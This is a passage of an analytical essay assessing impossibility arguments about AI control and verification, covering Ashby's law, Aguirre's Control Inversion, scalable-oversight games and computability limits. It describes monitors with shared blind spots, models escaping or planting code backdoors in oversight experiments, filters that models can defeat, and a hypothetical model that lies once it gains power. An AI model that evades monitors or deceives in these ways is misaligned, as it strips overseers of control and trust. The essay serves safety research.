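A fuse is a controller with that kind of action. It has two states, whole and blown, while the wiring in a house can go wrong in thousands of ways. Once the fuse blows, no current flows through it, whatever the fault. This breaks Ashby's assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If up to k disturbances can share an outcome under the same response, the minimum number of outcomes in his example falls from 16/4 to 16/(4k), so with k = 4 the regulator can hold all the disturbances to one outcome.

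A locked door similarly keeps out people whose brains are far more complex than the lock. A regulator only has to detect differences that affect the safety property. For the fuse, the only such difference is whether the current is above a limit.

So the third premise is false as a general law. The fuse works, though, because the dangerous current has to pass through it and can't search for another route, as a burglar might after finding a door locked. The fuse also relies on a simple quantity that separates dangerous currents from useful ones, and no known quantity does this for advice. A very simple controller is enough for some safety properties, which is one reason to limit where a learned system may operate, but for others the controller may need to understand nearly as much as the system does.

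### Aguirre's slow chief executive

The best-known recent argument from limits on control is Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025). Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, says meaningful human control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could not do this with a superintelligence, because trying to control it would pit them against a faster and more strategic opponent. Even a perfectly aligned system, he argues, would think too quickly and deeply for them to follow. He adds that competition pushes developers to hand over decisions and neglect safeguards.

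He compares the people in charge to the chief executive of a fast-growing company who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. The company gets through ten working weeks for each of the executive's working days, so reports would be out of date before the executive finished reading them. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, summarised the conclusion as a warning that people who survived superintelligence would still have lost their power.

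The analogy works only if controlling something requires keeping up with its decisions. Understanding a superintelligence might well take more information than anyone could absorb. But even a very slow executive could tell the bank to refuse any payment above a certain limit, and the bank would enforce this at the company's speed. Aguirre would presumably answer that a hostile company would find another bank. That is plausible, but then his argument depends mostly on the claim that the system will work against its controllers, and whether it will depends on what training produces rather than on how many options each side has.

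Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, question whether people need control over AI systems at all. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense requires enough variety to deal with whatever gets in the way, but it also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, goals that people can revise, and parts that don't work against each other. By this definition, people could keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved. They could also lose that control through disruption by AI systems far weaker than a superintelligence, even if no AI system gained control of anything.

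Aguirre accepts that formally verified systems, built with extreme care and made more capable only gradually, might lead to controlled superintelligence, so he doesn't claim that control is strictly impossible. He thinks this approach would take a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His conclusion is therefore mainly a forecast of what developers will do.

### The argument from what machines need

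Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written up much of Landry's reasoning, make a stronger claim. They argue that no artificial general intelligence (AGI) could stay safe in the long run, even if it started with good goals. By AGI they mean machinery that learns and no longer needs people to operate, repair or manufacture its parts. They call the theory substrate-needs convergence, and it runs roughly as follows:

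1. Such an AGI is a population of parts that keep changing as it learns new code and replaces hardware.
2. It can't foresee all the effects of these changes.
3. Some changes will happen to make a part better at lasting or at getting copied, and those will spread, as in evolution.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
5. Machines and people need different conditions. Melting silicon to make chips, for example, takes more than 1,400 °C.
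6. So the machines gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, without anyone or anything having planned it.

*Lenses of Control*, an essay defending the theory, identifies the fourth step as the main point of dispute. The case for that step resembles Ashby's law applied to a whole planet. To control its own effects, an AGI would have to detect them, model them, simulate what follows, compare the results with its goals and make corrections. *The Control Problem* argues that each of these processes is incomplete, that the gaps multiply, and that the AGI's control signals are a tiny subset of all the physical signals around it. Selection, by contrast, acts constantly on every effect of every part.

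This shows that complete control is impossible, but not that the control needed is greater than the control available. An AGI would have to suppress only changes that both spread and do harm, and it may not need to identify their causes. Computers already correct errors without identifying whether heat or a cosmic ray caused them. If a machine stores three copies of a bit and uses the majority value, and each copy is wrong one time in 1,000 independently of the others, the result is wrong about three times in a million. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which sets out the theory premise by premise, a defender grants that this works for single bits but doubts that it extends to a large neural network or a whole automated economy whose code keeps changing. The doubt is fair, but the theory needs a proof, and the essay explicitly leaves proving the fourth step outside its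 scope. *The Control Problem* also leaves out the formal reasoning. A reader who wanted to know where to find the proof was asked to be patient.

Critics also point out that engineers run complicated systems with low failure rates, and that small errors need not build up. *Lenses of Control* replies that the critics are considering the wrong kind of error. Aircraft engineers have mostly succeeded in preventing crashes, but they have put much less effort into controlling the wider effects of jet travel on society, which then influence which aircraft people build next. The distinction is useful, but engineers' lack of effort to control these effects is weak evidence that they can't be controlled.

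In the LessWrong discussion of *The Control Problem*, a critic observes that India's Hindu majority has never accepted using cattle for meat, although it would be useful. Groups can evidently keep to a restraint for many generations, and designers might build a stronger one into machines. The critic concludes that the argument shows at most a practical difficulty, not a logical impossibility. Ellen replies that examples from human society don't carry over to self-sufficient machines, and that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. The second point may be right as policy, but in making it Ellen gives up the stronger claim that control is logically impossible.

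The same reasoning also seems to prove that people must destroy their own habitat, since they can't foresee the effects of their technology either. *Lenses of Control* answers that people depend on the living world, and that this dependence restrains them. But if dependence can limit selection without anyone tracking every effect, it could do the same for machines whose chips only people can make. The theory doesn't cover such machines, because they are not self-sufficient. The argument is therefore best read as a reason not to let machines take over all of their own production. It also concerns the long term, which Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, defines in practice as over a thousand years.

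### Using AI systems as overseers

People don't have to supply all the variety themselves. In 1958 Ashby noted that a well-organised team of n people could handle perhaps n times as much as one person. AI systems can join the team, and their abilities grow along with those of the systems they monitor. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim of scalable oversight research as finding ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. It also cites cases in which feedback from small, specialised checking models improved a strong language model.

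Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how far this can go. They had language models play games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the Houdini's rating is E_H and the Guard's is E_G, the Guard wins with probability

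1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in 11.

They then related these ratings to general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena scores, which are based on users' votes between chatbots' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a system can play, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off when there is nothing left to gain, as with perfect players of tic-tac-toe. A simple counting game showed this pattern. The four games meant to represent oversight had different slopes. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, and in Debate and Wargames the Houdinis hardly improved. In Backdoor Code the Houdinis gained more because stronger models produced more working backdoors, though these were no harder to spot.

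These slopes bear on the third premise. If the Guard's line is steeper, oversight becomes easier as both sides improve, provided the gap between them stays the same, but if the Houdini's line is steeper, the overseers fall behind. The results include both cases.

For overseeing a much stronger model, Engels and colleagues consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so they multiply the steps' success rates. Suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either rating. Across a general gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 76% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 91% of the time each, or 83% together. With four steps, the overall rate falls to 80%. If the Guard has no such advantage,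 using two steps instead of one lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%.

For the real games, they estimated success across a 400-point gap with the best number of steps:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
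| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden flaw in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The rate for Debate is the highest of the four, but it is hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. All four rates are far too low for anything dangerous, and they fall further as the gap widens. They are also rough, because the models, such as GPT-4o, are long out of date and acted as adversaries only because a prompt told them to. In Wargames, another model decided whether the escape had succeeded. The results are better evidence that a large gap is dangerous than of how often real oversight would fail.

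Developers can also make the overseer more cautious instead of more capable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making agents act conservatively with conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a threshold that limits errors on similar new ones. This provides formal guarantees for overseeing a system in use, though such guarantees depend on the new cases resembling the old.

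### When overseers fail together

Adding overseers helps most when they fail on different cases. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1% of harmful actions. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss about 5%, fifty times as many.

Engels and colleagues multiply the success rates along a chain, which assumes that the steps are independent. They acknowledge that real steps might depend on each other in ways that compound errors or reduce them. Compounding seems likely when each overseer has passed inspection by the one before, because a flaw that the first overseer can't recognise could carry through the whole chain.

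Overseers need different weaknesses if they are to fail independently. Models trained by one company on much the same text will probably misread many of the same things, so it would help to use different training data and methods. Giving the overseers different evidence would also help. One could read the system's messages while another checks the bank's record of payments. A third could be an ordinary, non-learned program that enforces a spending limit. The overseers should reach their verdicts without seeing each other's.

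Developers can check whether monitors share blind spots by planting harmful actions. If they plant 10,000 and each of three monitors independently misses 10%, about 10 should get past all three. If 500 get past all three, the monitors share a weakness. Even a good result would hold only for actions like the planted ones. A system that can try many actions and learn which ones the monitors catch may find the few that get past all of them, so the overseers also have to keep it from practising against the monitors.

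## What mathematics proves about checking a system for safety

Overseers can catch only what they notice, and a capable system may find what they miss. But a proof that a system has a safety property applies to every input it covers, including inputs nobody thought to try. People who think safe AI is impossible often reply that mathematics rules out such proofs. Most of the theorems they cite derive from a result Alan Turing published in 1936.

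### The halting problem

Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. If somebody had such a procedure, D, they could write a program G that reads the text of any program, uses D to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When G is given its own text, it loops forever if D predicts that it will halt, and halts if D predicts that it will loop. D is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

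It is a short step from here to AI safety. Take any program P and build an agent that works as follows:

1. The agent runs P in a simulation, where P can't affect anything outside.
2. If P halts, the agent does something harmful.
3. If P never halts, the agent never gets past the first step, so it does no harm.

The agent is dangerous exactly when P halts, so a verifier that was right about every agent could be used to determine whether any given program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so no verifier is right about every agent.

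Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to superintelligence in 2021, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in an essay on predicting AI systems. Alfonseca's group considered a containment program that works out in advance whether an AI system would harm people and runs the system only if it would not. They concluded that no such program could work for every AI system and every input.

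The argument matters less when software can detect harm as it happens. If the harmful act is a single operation, such as opening a particular valve, another program can block that operation whenever the agent attempts it, without determining whether P halts.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on the program's behaviour and some programs have it while others don't. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to almost every question about what programs do.

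The proof resembles the previous one. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing counts as safe, and let Q be any unsafe program. For any program P, build a new program that runs P silently and then, if P halts, behaves like Q. The new program is unsafe exactly when P halts, so a perfect safety checker would again solve the halting problem. If doing nothing counts as unsafe, as it might for a life-support machine, the same proof works with a safe program in place of Q.

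A cleverer definition of harm therefore can't avoid the problem if it still defines harm by behaviour. Alfonseca's group also concluded from Rice's theorem that nobody could always tell whether a program was superintelligent.

Some properties of a program's text, by contrast, can always be checked. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Similarly, a gatekeeper can reject every program that contains an instruction to open the valve. This rule excludes some harmless programs that never reach the instruction, but it never lets through a program that opens the valve.

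Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Rice's reasoning applies equally to pocket calculators. No general method can decide whether a program behaves like a calculator, because someone could write one that adds correctly unless some program P halts. People still build reliable calculators by avoiding programs of that kind.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the result leaves AI developers with a heavy burden of proof. A highly intelligent system can probably simulate any program, and language models can do so if they have external storage. They argue that, strictly speaking, one can show safety only for systems that lack this ability. This is too strict, because an interpreter that can run every program but has no instruction for opening the valve will never open it. The difficulty arises only when a system's harmful acts can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation.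 That is hard to rule out for an agent with wide powers, so developers of such agents do face this burden.

The same essay also argues that no simple procedure could predict the safety of even one particular highly intelligent system. Its reasoning is that an intelligent system can't know the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates, yet if a simple procedure could predict whether the system would do harm, the system could run it on itself and learn part of the result early. But that part may be quite uninformative. A judge who can impose at most five years in prison knows before the trial that the sentence won't be longer, but still has to think about what it should be. Similarly, limits on a system's powers can make some facts about its behaviour predictable without replacing its deliberation.

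### Why danger is easier to confirm than safety

The halting argument is asymmetric. Someone who keeps watching P will eventually see it halt if it does, but may wait forever without learning anything if it doesn't. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this asymmetry to a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

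Suppose a program is safe if it never performs some forbidden operation. A rulebook can cover every violation, because a record of the run up to the forbidden step proves that the violation occurred. But no sound rulebook can cover every safe program, because no finite record establishes that the operation will never happen.

Neither rulebook can be complete for two other rules. The first is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. Two copies of a report that match so far may differ later, and if one copy is shorter, an observer can't tell whether it has ended or is still being produced. The second is that the program must eventually answer every request. Answering a thousand requests doesn't prove that it will answer the next, and an answer that hasn't arrived may still come.

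Ordinary-looking programs can raise these problems. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but they have not proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify the program. A proof would certify this program but would not help with others of its kind.

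Every sound rulebook also fails to certify some safe program that is not much longer than the program that checks the rulebook's evidence. This safe program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and be unsafe, but a sound rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe.

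But such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, running each one for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. Random programs are a poor model of what an AI assistant writes, and an assistant trying to deceive the gatekeeper could delay the harm for as long as it liked. The experiment still helps correct the idea that undecidable cases are everywhere.

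The theorem assumes programs with no limit on time or memory, treats harm as a single named operation, and requires a checker to classify every program correctly. The task is easier if the checker may refuse safe programs. Linux, for instance, has a verifier for eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the operating system's core, and it admits only those it can prove safe. But a checker of this kind can refuse many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible rule, which refuses any program that contains the forbidden operation, on complete sets of very small machines. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

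For people who write safety requirements, this means that "the program publishes a signed record before it acts" is easier to certify than "the program never acts secretly", because a finite log can show that the signed record came before the action.

### A question the system can't answer about itself

Self-reference also limits what a system can truthfully claim. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

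In the simplest version of the proof, a system A always gives one of three answers about a program: that it halts, that it doesn't, or "don't know". Consider a program that runs A on the program's own text, then loops forever if A answers that the program halts and stops at once otherwise. Either definite answer would be false, so if A is safe it must answer "don't know", and the program stops. A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that the program halts. A can never give that answer, so it isn't an AGI by the proof's definition.

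The proof is sound, but the person in it has no deep advantage over the machine. A second AI system that trusted A could also give the right answer. People can also be in A's position. Nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?", although a bystander who sees them stay silent can answer it correctly. The definition of AGI excludes a system that fails at a single problem, even one about itself that somebody designed to defeat it. "Safe" here means only that the system never makes false claims, so the theorem leaves open whether a highly capable general system could avoid harming people. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions could make the three properties compatible.

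They prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. None of these results requires the system to be large or learned, so they would apply equally to a hand-written program.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about one version of a system need not apply to the next, which matters if the system can change its own code. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no procedure can determine from a program's certified safety today whether it will still be safe after the next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe under the rule.

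Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can remain valid only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour, in which case it is no longer general. The paper argues that a more capable supervisor would not help, because anything able to audit a general system would itself be general and need its own auditor, and so on without end.

The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It rules out a universal test of modifications, but developers can restrict how a system modifies itself so that they don't need one. In Melo and colleagues' filtered system, for example, a fixed judge replaces any output it rejects. The network could retrain itself every night and change its behavior, and the system's outputs would all still pass the judge, as long as the network couldn't alter the judge.

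Another possibility is to let a system install a new version only if it supplies a proof that the new version is safe. A small program can check a proof even if finding it took great intelligence, so the checker doesn't have to be a general intelligence that needs its own supervisor.

Gumbau Mezquita treats methods of this kind as sacrificing some generality, speed or exactness. This is fair, since a system that must prove every change safe has to forgo improvements it can't prove safe. But nobody has shown that the sacrifice must be large. It might be small for, say, a system that changes only its knowledge of chemistry, and very large for one that redesigns itself from scratch.

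### When checking is possible but too expensive

Strictly speaking, the halting argument doesn't apply to a language model by itself. It reads a limited amount of text and calculates with limited precision, so it lacks the unbounded memory that the argument requires, as Agarwal (2026) acknowledges in *No Certificate for Alignment*. Any computer is finite too. If a run has a bounded length, somebody could in principle check every possible run, and the question becomes how much computation that would take.

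Checking inputs one at a time is even less feasible here than for the forty-character message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. But a proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x), and the safety property is that its output never falls below 1. The first term is at least x and the second is at least 1 − x, so their sum is at least 1 for every x.

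The network in this example has two ReLUs, the most common kind of unit. A ReLU is "on" when its input is positive, and passes that number through. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. For any given combination of on and off units, the network reduces to simple linear arithmetic, and a checker can quickly find the lowest possible output. The difficulty is that n units can have up to 2^n combinations.

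In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Großmann also cites a 2026 result about a simplified kind of transformer, in which each attention step reads from exactly one position in the text. Checking simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still, because the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann notes that both results concern the worst case and don't imply that every system is hard to check.

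An experiment in Agarwal illustrates the difference. Agarwal trains a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then checks it with a fast method that tracks only the range of values each unit can take. The method certified a region covering 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions of 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theory, but a slower, exact method could settle the question for the whole square. Each of the 32 units switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. An ordinary computer could check all of them almost instantly.

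The fast method failed because it tracks only ranges, which loses information. If x lies between 0 and 1, the method concludes that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. These losses add up from layer to layer. This is a serious problem for large networks, which have far too many pieces for an exact check. However, the failure on the small network shows a weakness of this method and does not establish a limit on all methods.

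Checking can still be slow when programs have a time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for T steps, a checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on some of them. Otherwise somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. So a checker that is always right can't be much faster in every case than running the program in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't do damage, and seeing what it does. A faster checker has to make mistakes or leave some programs undecided.

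### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal combines these limits into a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, complete if it approves every safe one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

| What the verifier gives up | Example | What remains |
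|---|---|---|
| Speed | An exact solver that examines every case | A correct verdict on every system, possibly after an impossibly long wait |
| Completeness | The fast method that tracks ranges | Every approval is correct, but some safe systems fail to get one |
| Soundness | A pass mark on a set of tests | Safe systems pass, but so may some unsafe ones |

One half of the argument rests on the hardness of checking ReLU networks, and holds if NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe. The other half is meant to hold even if such a solution exists. Agarwal reasons that a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and that for any limited set there will be a safe system and an unsafe one that respond identically to all of them.

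The paper illustrates this with systems that output 1 for numbers above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A system is safe if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tries no input in that range can't tell the safe system from the unsafe one. With nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a sound verifier would have to reject every safe system with a threshold above zero.

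But a verifier that can read the system's parameters needs no tests, because it can check directly whether the threshold is above 0.05. The second half of the argument therefore applies only to verifiers that treat the system as a black box, as an outside customer must. Developers can read every weight, though they may not understand what they read. This is a gap in current knowledge about networks, and Agarwal's theorem doesn't show that it is permanent.

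So the first half alone is enough to establish the trilemma for general-purpose verifiers. The trilemma's most useful consequence is a standard for safety claims. Agarwal proposes that anyone who claims a system is safe should state which of the three properties their method gives up, and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover. By this standard, a good score on a set of harmful requests is evidence about how the system handles those requests, but doesn't guarantee how it handles others.

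### Filters that know less than the model

Many developers put filters around a model instead of trying to verify it. An input filter blocks dangerous requests, and an output filter blocks dangerous answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove limits on both under standard cryptographic assumptions.

For input filters much faster than the model they guard, they show that some possible models respond harmfully to requests that no such filter can tell from innocent ones. The speed gap is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would take as much computing power to run and would raise the same doubts about its own safety. If the model cooperates with the attacker, slower filters fail too.

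A model can provably produce answers that are harmful by some standard but that no efficient output filter can tell apart from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that developers need access to its internal workings. This goes beyond the theorems, which establish only that some models defeat filters. The researchers concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a reasonable warning against relying on a filter alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have the weakness.

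The theorems' assumptions also mean that they don't rule out every filter. The theorem on inputs assumes that innocent requests are varied enough to disguise dangerous ones. A bank's assistant that accepts only twenty fixed commands doesn't meet that condition, although it is much less useful than one that accepts any request. The theorem on outputs uses a standard of harm chosen for the proof along with the model, so it doesn't show that the harms people actually worry about are unrecognisable.

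### Whether a tolerance for error helps

Engineers usually accept a small failure rate, so it matters whether the impossibility results still hold when a little error is allowed. Yao says they do. Three of the paper's claims are worth testing.

The first claim is that safe networks have measure zero among all possible networks, like the points of a line drawn on a sheet of paper, so a network chosen at random would have zero probability of being safe. Yao defines a network's safety margin, a number that must be at least ε for the network to count as safe, and correctly notes that the margin changes continuously as the weights change. But this continuity undermines the proof. If a network's margin is above ε, a small enough change in its weights leaves the margin above ε, so networks with nearly the same weights are safe too. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change can always push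 the margin below ε, but that is possible only for safe networks whose margin is exactly ε.

A one-weight network shows that the set of safe weights need not have measure zero. The network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by its weight, and its output is unsafe if it exceeds 1. Every weight up to 1 is safe, so the safe range is infinitely long. The safe set would have measure zero if safety required an exact value, such as an output of exactly 1 when the input is 1. Allowing an error of 0.01 in that output widens the single safe weight to a range from 0.99 to 1.01. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random rules met a 1% tolerance, which also fits a small safe set much better than one of measure zero.

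The second claim is that verification stays intractable even when some error is acceptable. Yao shows that checking for perfect safety is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true in every case. The proof turns a formula with m yes-or-no variables into a system that is safe if the formula is true in every case. If the formula is false in even one of the 2^m cases, the system's error rate is at least 1 in 2^m. The proof therefore covers only tolerances below 1 in 2^m, which are too small to permit a single error.

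The proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for systems with at most 29 yes-or-no inputs, because it requires a tolerance below 1 in 2^m, where m is the number of inputs. With 29 inputs there are about 540 million possible combinations, and a computer can try them all. Yao nevertheless says that this tolerance, typical of aviation and medicine, falls squarely within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. Checking larger systems might still be hard for other reasons, and estimating a failure rate from tests has its own limits, but this theorem doesn't show that checking them is hard.

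Yao has a better argument for why the worst case matters. Attackers look for inputs on which a system fails, and a capable system with bad aims might do the same. A low failure rate on typical inputs doesn't protect against this, because an attacker needs only one bad input and can use it repeatedly. The requirement may then be that no bad input exists, or at least that none is feasible to find, in which case the tolerance for error helps much less.

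Yao's third claim is that no AI system can be safety-critical, meaning fit for uses where failure could kill. Yao argues that safety-critical engineering requires a complete list of ways to fail, and that people use AI where they can't make such a list. But engineers can establish a particular property without listing every way the system could fail, just as they can know that a fuse will cut off an excessive current without listing every fault in a house's wiring. Learned systems can also do narrow jobs with precise requirements, and researchers have proved particular properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. According to Agarwal, exact verification is practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers, even though the computation required is exponential in the worst case.

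The claim is more plausible for a general assistant that gives medical advice, controls machinery and writes its own software. But it would then be a claim about what engineers can specify today, not about logical impossibility.

### Programs built for proof

The most common reply to all these theorems is that nobody needs a verifier that works on every program. Programmers can write one program together with a proof that it is safe. Some operating environments already accept proof-carrying code, where the computer checks each program's proof before running the program. Programs without a proof don't run, so the undecidable ones do no harm. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI hope to do something similar for advanced AI systems.

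Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from operations that are each proved safe, and requiring every system to halt after a finite number of steps. The halting requirement removes the undecidability, but checking a system can still take a lot of computation, and the system can do a lot of harm before it halts. Operations that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, reading a confidential file and then sending a message can leak the file's contents. The proposal therefore works only for safety properties that still hold when safe operations are combined, or with an extra proof about the combinations.

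Gumbau Mezquita objects that even finite systems can't be verified as a class. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. One can check any single finite system, but an AGI that modifies itself might turn into any of infinitely many others, so its safety certificate would have to cover them all. This objection assumes that developers can't restrict what the system turns into. If it may install only versions that come with a proof of safety, nobody has to certify the rest.

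Others use impossibility results to guide design. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, proposes that each result should yield a boundary that engineers can compute, a measurement of what is lost by crossing it and a design rule. The main example is a proof that a transformer's accuracy collapses beyond a certain depth of reasoning, and that this limit is set by the transformer's design, whatever its training. Guo measured the depth at between 19 and 31 in twelve designs. Engineers can hand longer calculations to external tools. The halting problem fits this approach only loosely because it provides no number, but it does give engineers a reason to demand a proof with each program instead of trying to judge arbitrary code.

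Yampolskiy has endorsed a version of this view. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) describe impossibility theorems as guidelines, reminders and warnings. They sort the theorems by what goes wrong: limits of logical deduction, limits of learning from finite experience, different causes that produce identical data, goals that conflict, and problems that take too many resources to solve. They conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. Their table of results, which rates how well each is proved, lists the uncontrollability of AI, Yampolskiy's best-known claim, as proved without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions".

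The deductive results rule out a 100% guarantee from a method that must handle every program, but they still allow one for a particular program, such as the interpreter with no instruction for opening the valve. That guarantee covers only the program, and it assumes that the hardware works and that nobody opens the valve by hand.

### What the theorems establish

These results show that no method can recognise every safe program and never approve a dangerous one. They don't show that safe and capable systems don't exist. In the halting argument, the agent is safe whenever P never halts, and the only difficulty is knowing whether P halts. Nor do the results show that nobody could recognise any safe and capable system.

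Similarly, some networks would take impossibly long to check by any known method. It doesn't follow that the networks people want to use are among them, or that developers couldn't train networks that are easier to check. No theorem proves the forecast that developers won't do so in time.

This is little comfort to someone deciding whether to release a large language model today. A proof needs a precise statement of what is to be proved, and nobody has one for harmless advice. Whether an answer does harm also depends on who reads it and what they do next, so proving it harmless would require a model of the world as well as of the network. These obstacles don't come from computability theory, so they would remain even if the halting problem could be solved.

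## What tests can show, and whether small risks add up to certain failure

Without a proof, developers have to judge a learned system by how it behaves in tests. They give it thousands of tasks, including some meant to provoke bad behaviour, and count how often it fails. Some pessimists argue that good behaviour in tests is no evidence of what the system will do later. Others accept that tests can show that a risk is small, but argue that if people take even a small risk often enough, failure becomes nearly certain.

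### Truthful until a date

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, the University of Tampa philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that tests can't show which rule a language model has learned. It might have learned to tell people the truth. Or it might have learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Every answer the model gave before that date fits both rules, so no earlier test could tell them apart. The date has passed, but anyone can restate the argument with a later one. Arvan thinks looking inside the network doesn't help, because that also gives evidence only about the situations researchers have tried.

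Arvan's argument is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in the 1950s. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. If Arvan's argument worked as it stands, it would also show that nobody can know whether a bridge will hold tomorrow.

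The same difficulty applies to his remedy, which is to keep AI systems in line as societies do with people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. The same data would fit a system that always responds to deterrence and one that stops responding at some future date. If evidence can't support any prediction about the system, it can't support the prediction that deterrence will work.

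In the journal paper behind the article, Arvan concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because infinitely many bad rules match each good one up to some date. But, as with the earlier counts of possible systems, the number of alternatives doesn't determine how likely they are. Suppose somebody is 50% confident that a model will always be truthful, and gives a 25% chance that it will start lying after one year, 12.5% after two years, and so on forever. Infinitely many of these possibilities are bad, yet together they are only as likely as the good one. If the model is still truthful in the fourth year, three of the bad possibilities are ruled out, and confidence that it will always be truthful rises to 89%. Other starting beliefs would give other answers, so Arvan needs some reason to think lying is likely besides the number of ways it could happen.

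### Why a test of a bridge carries over

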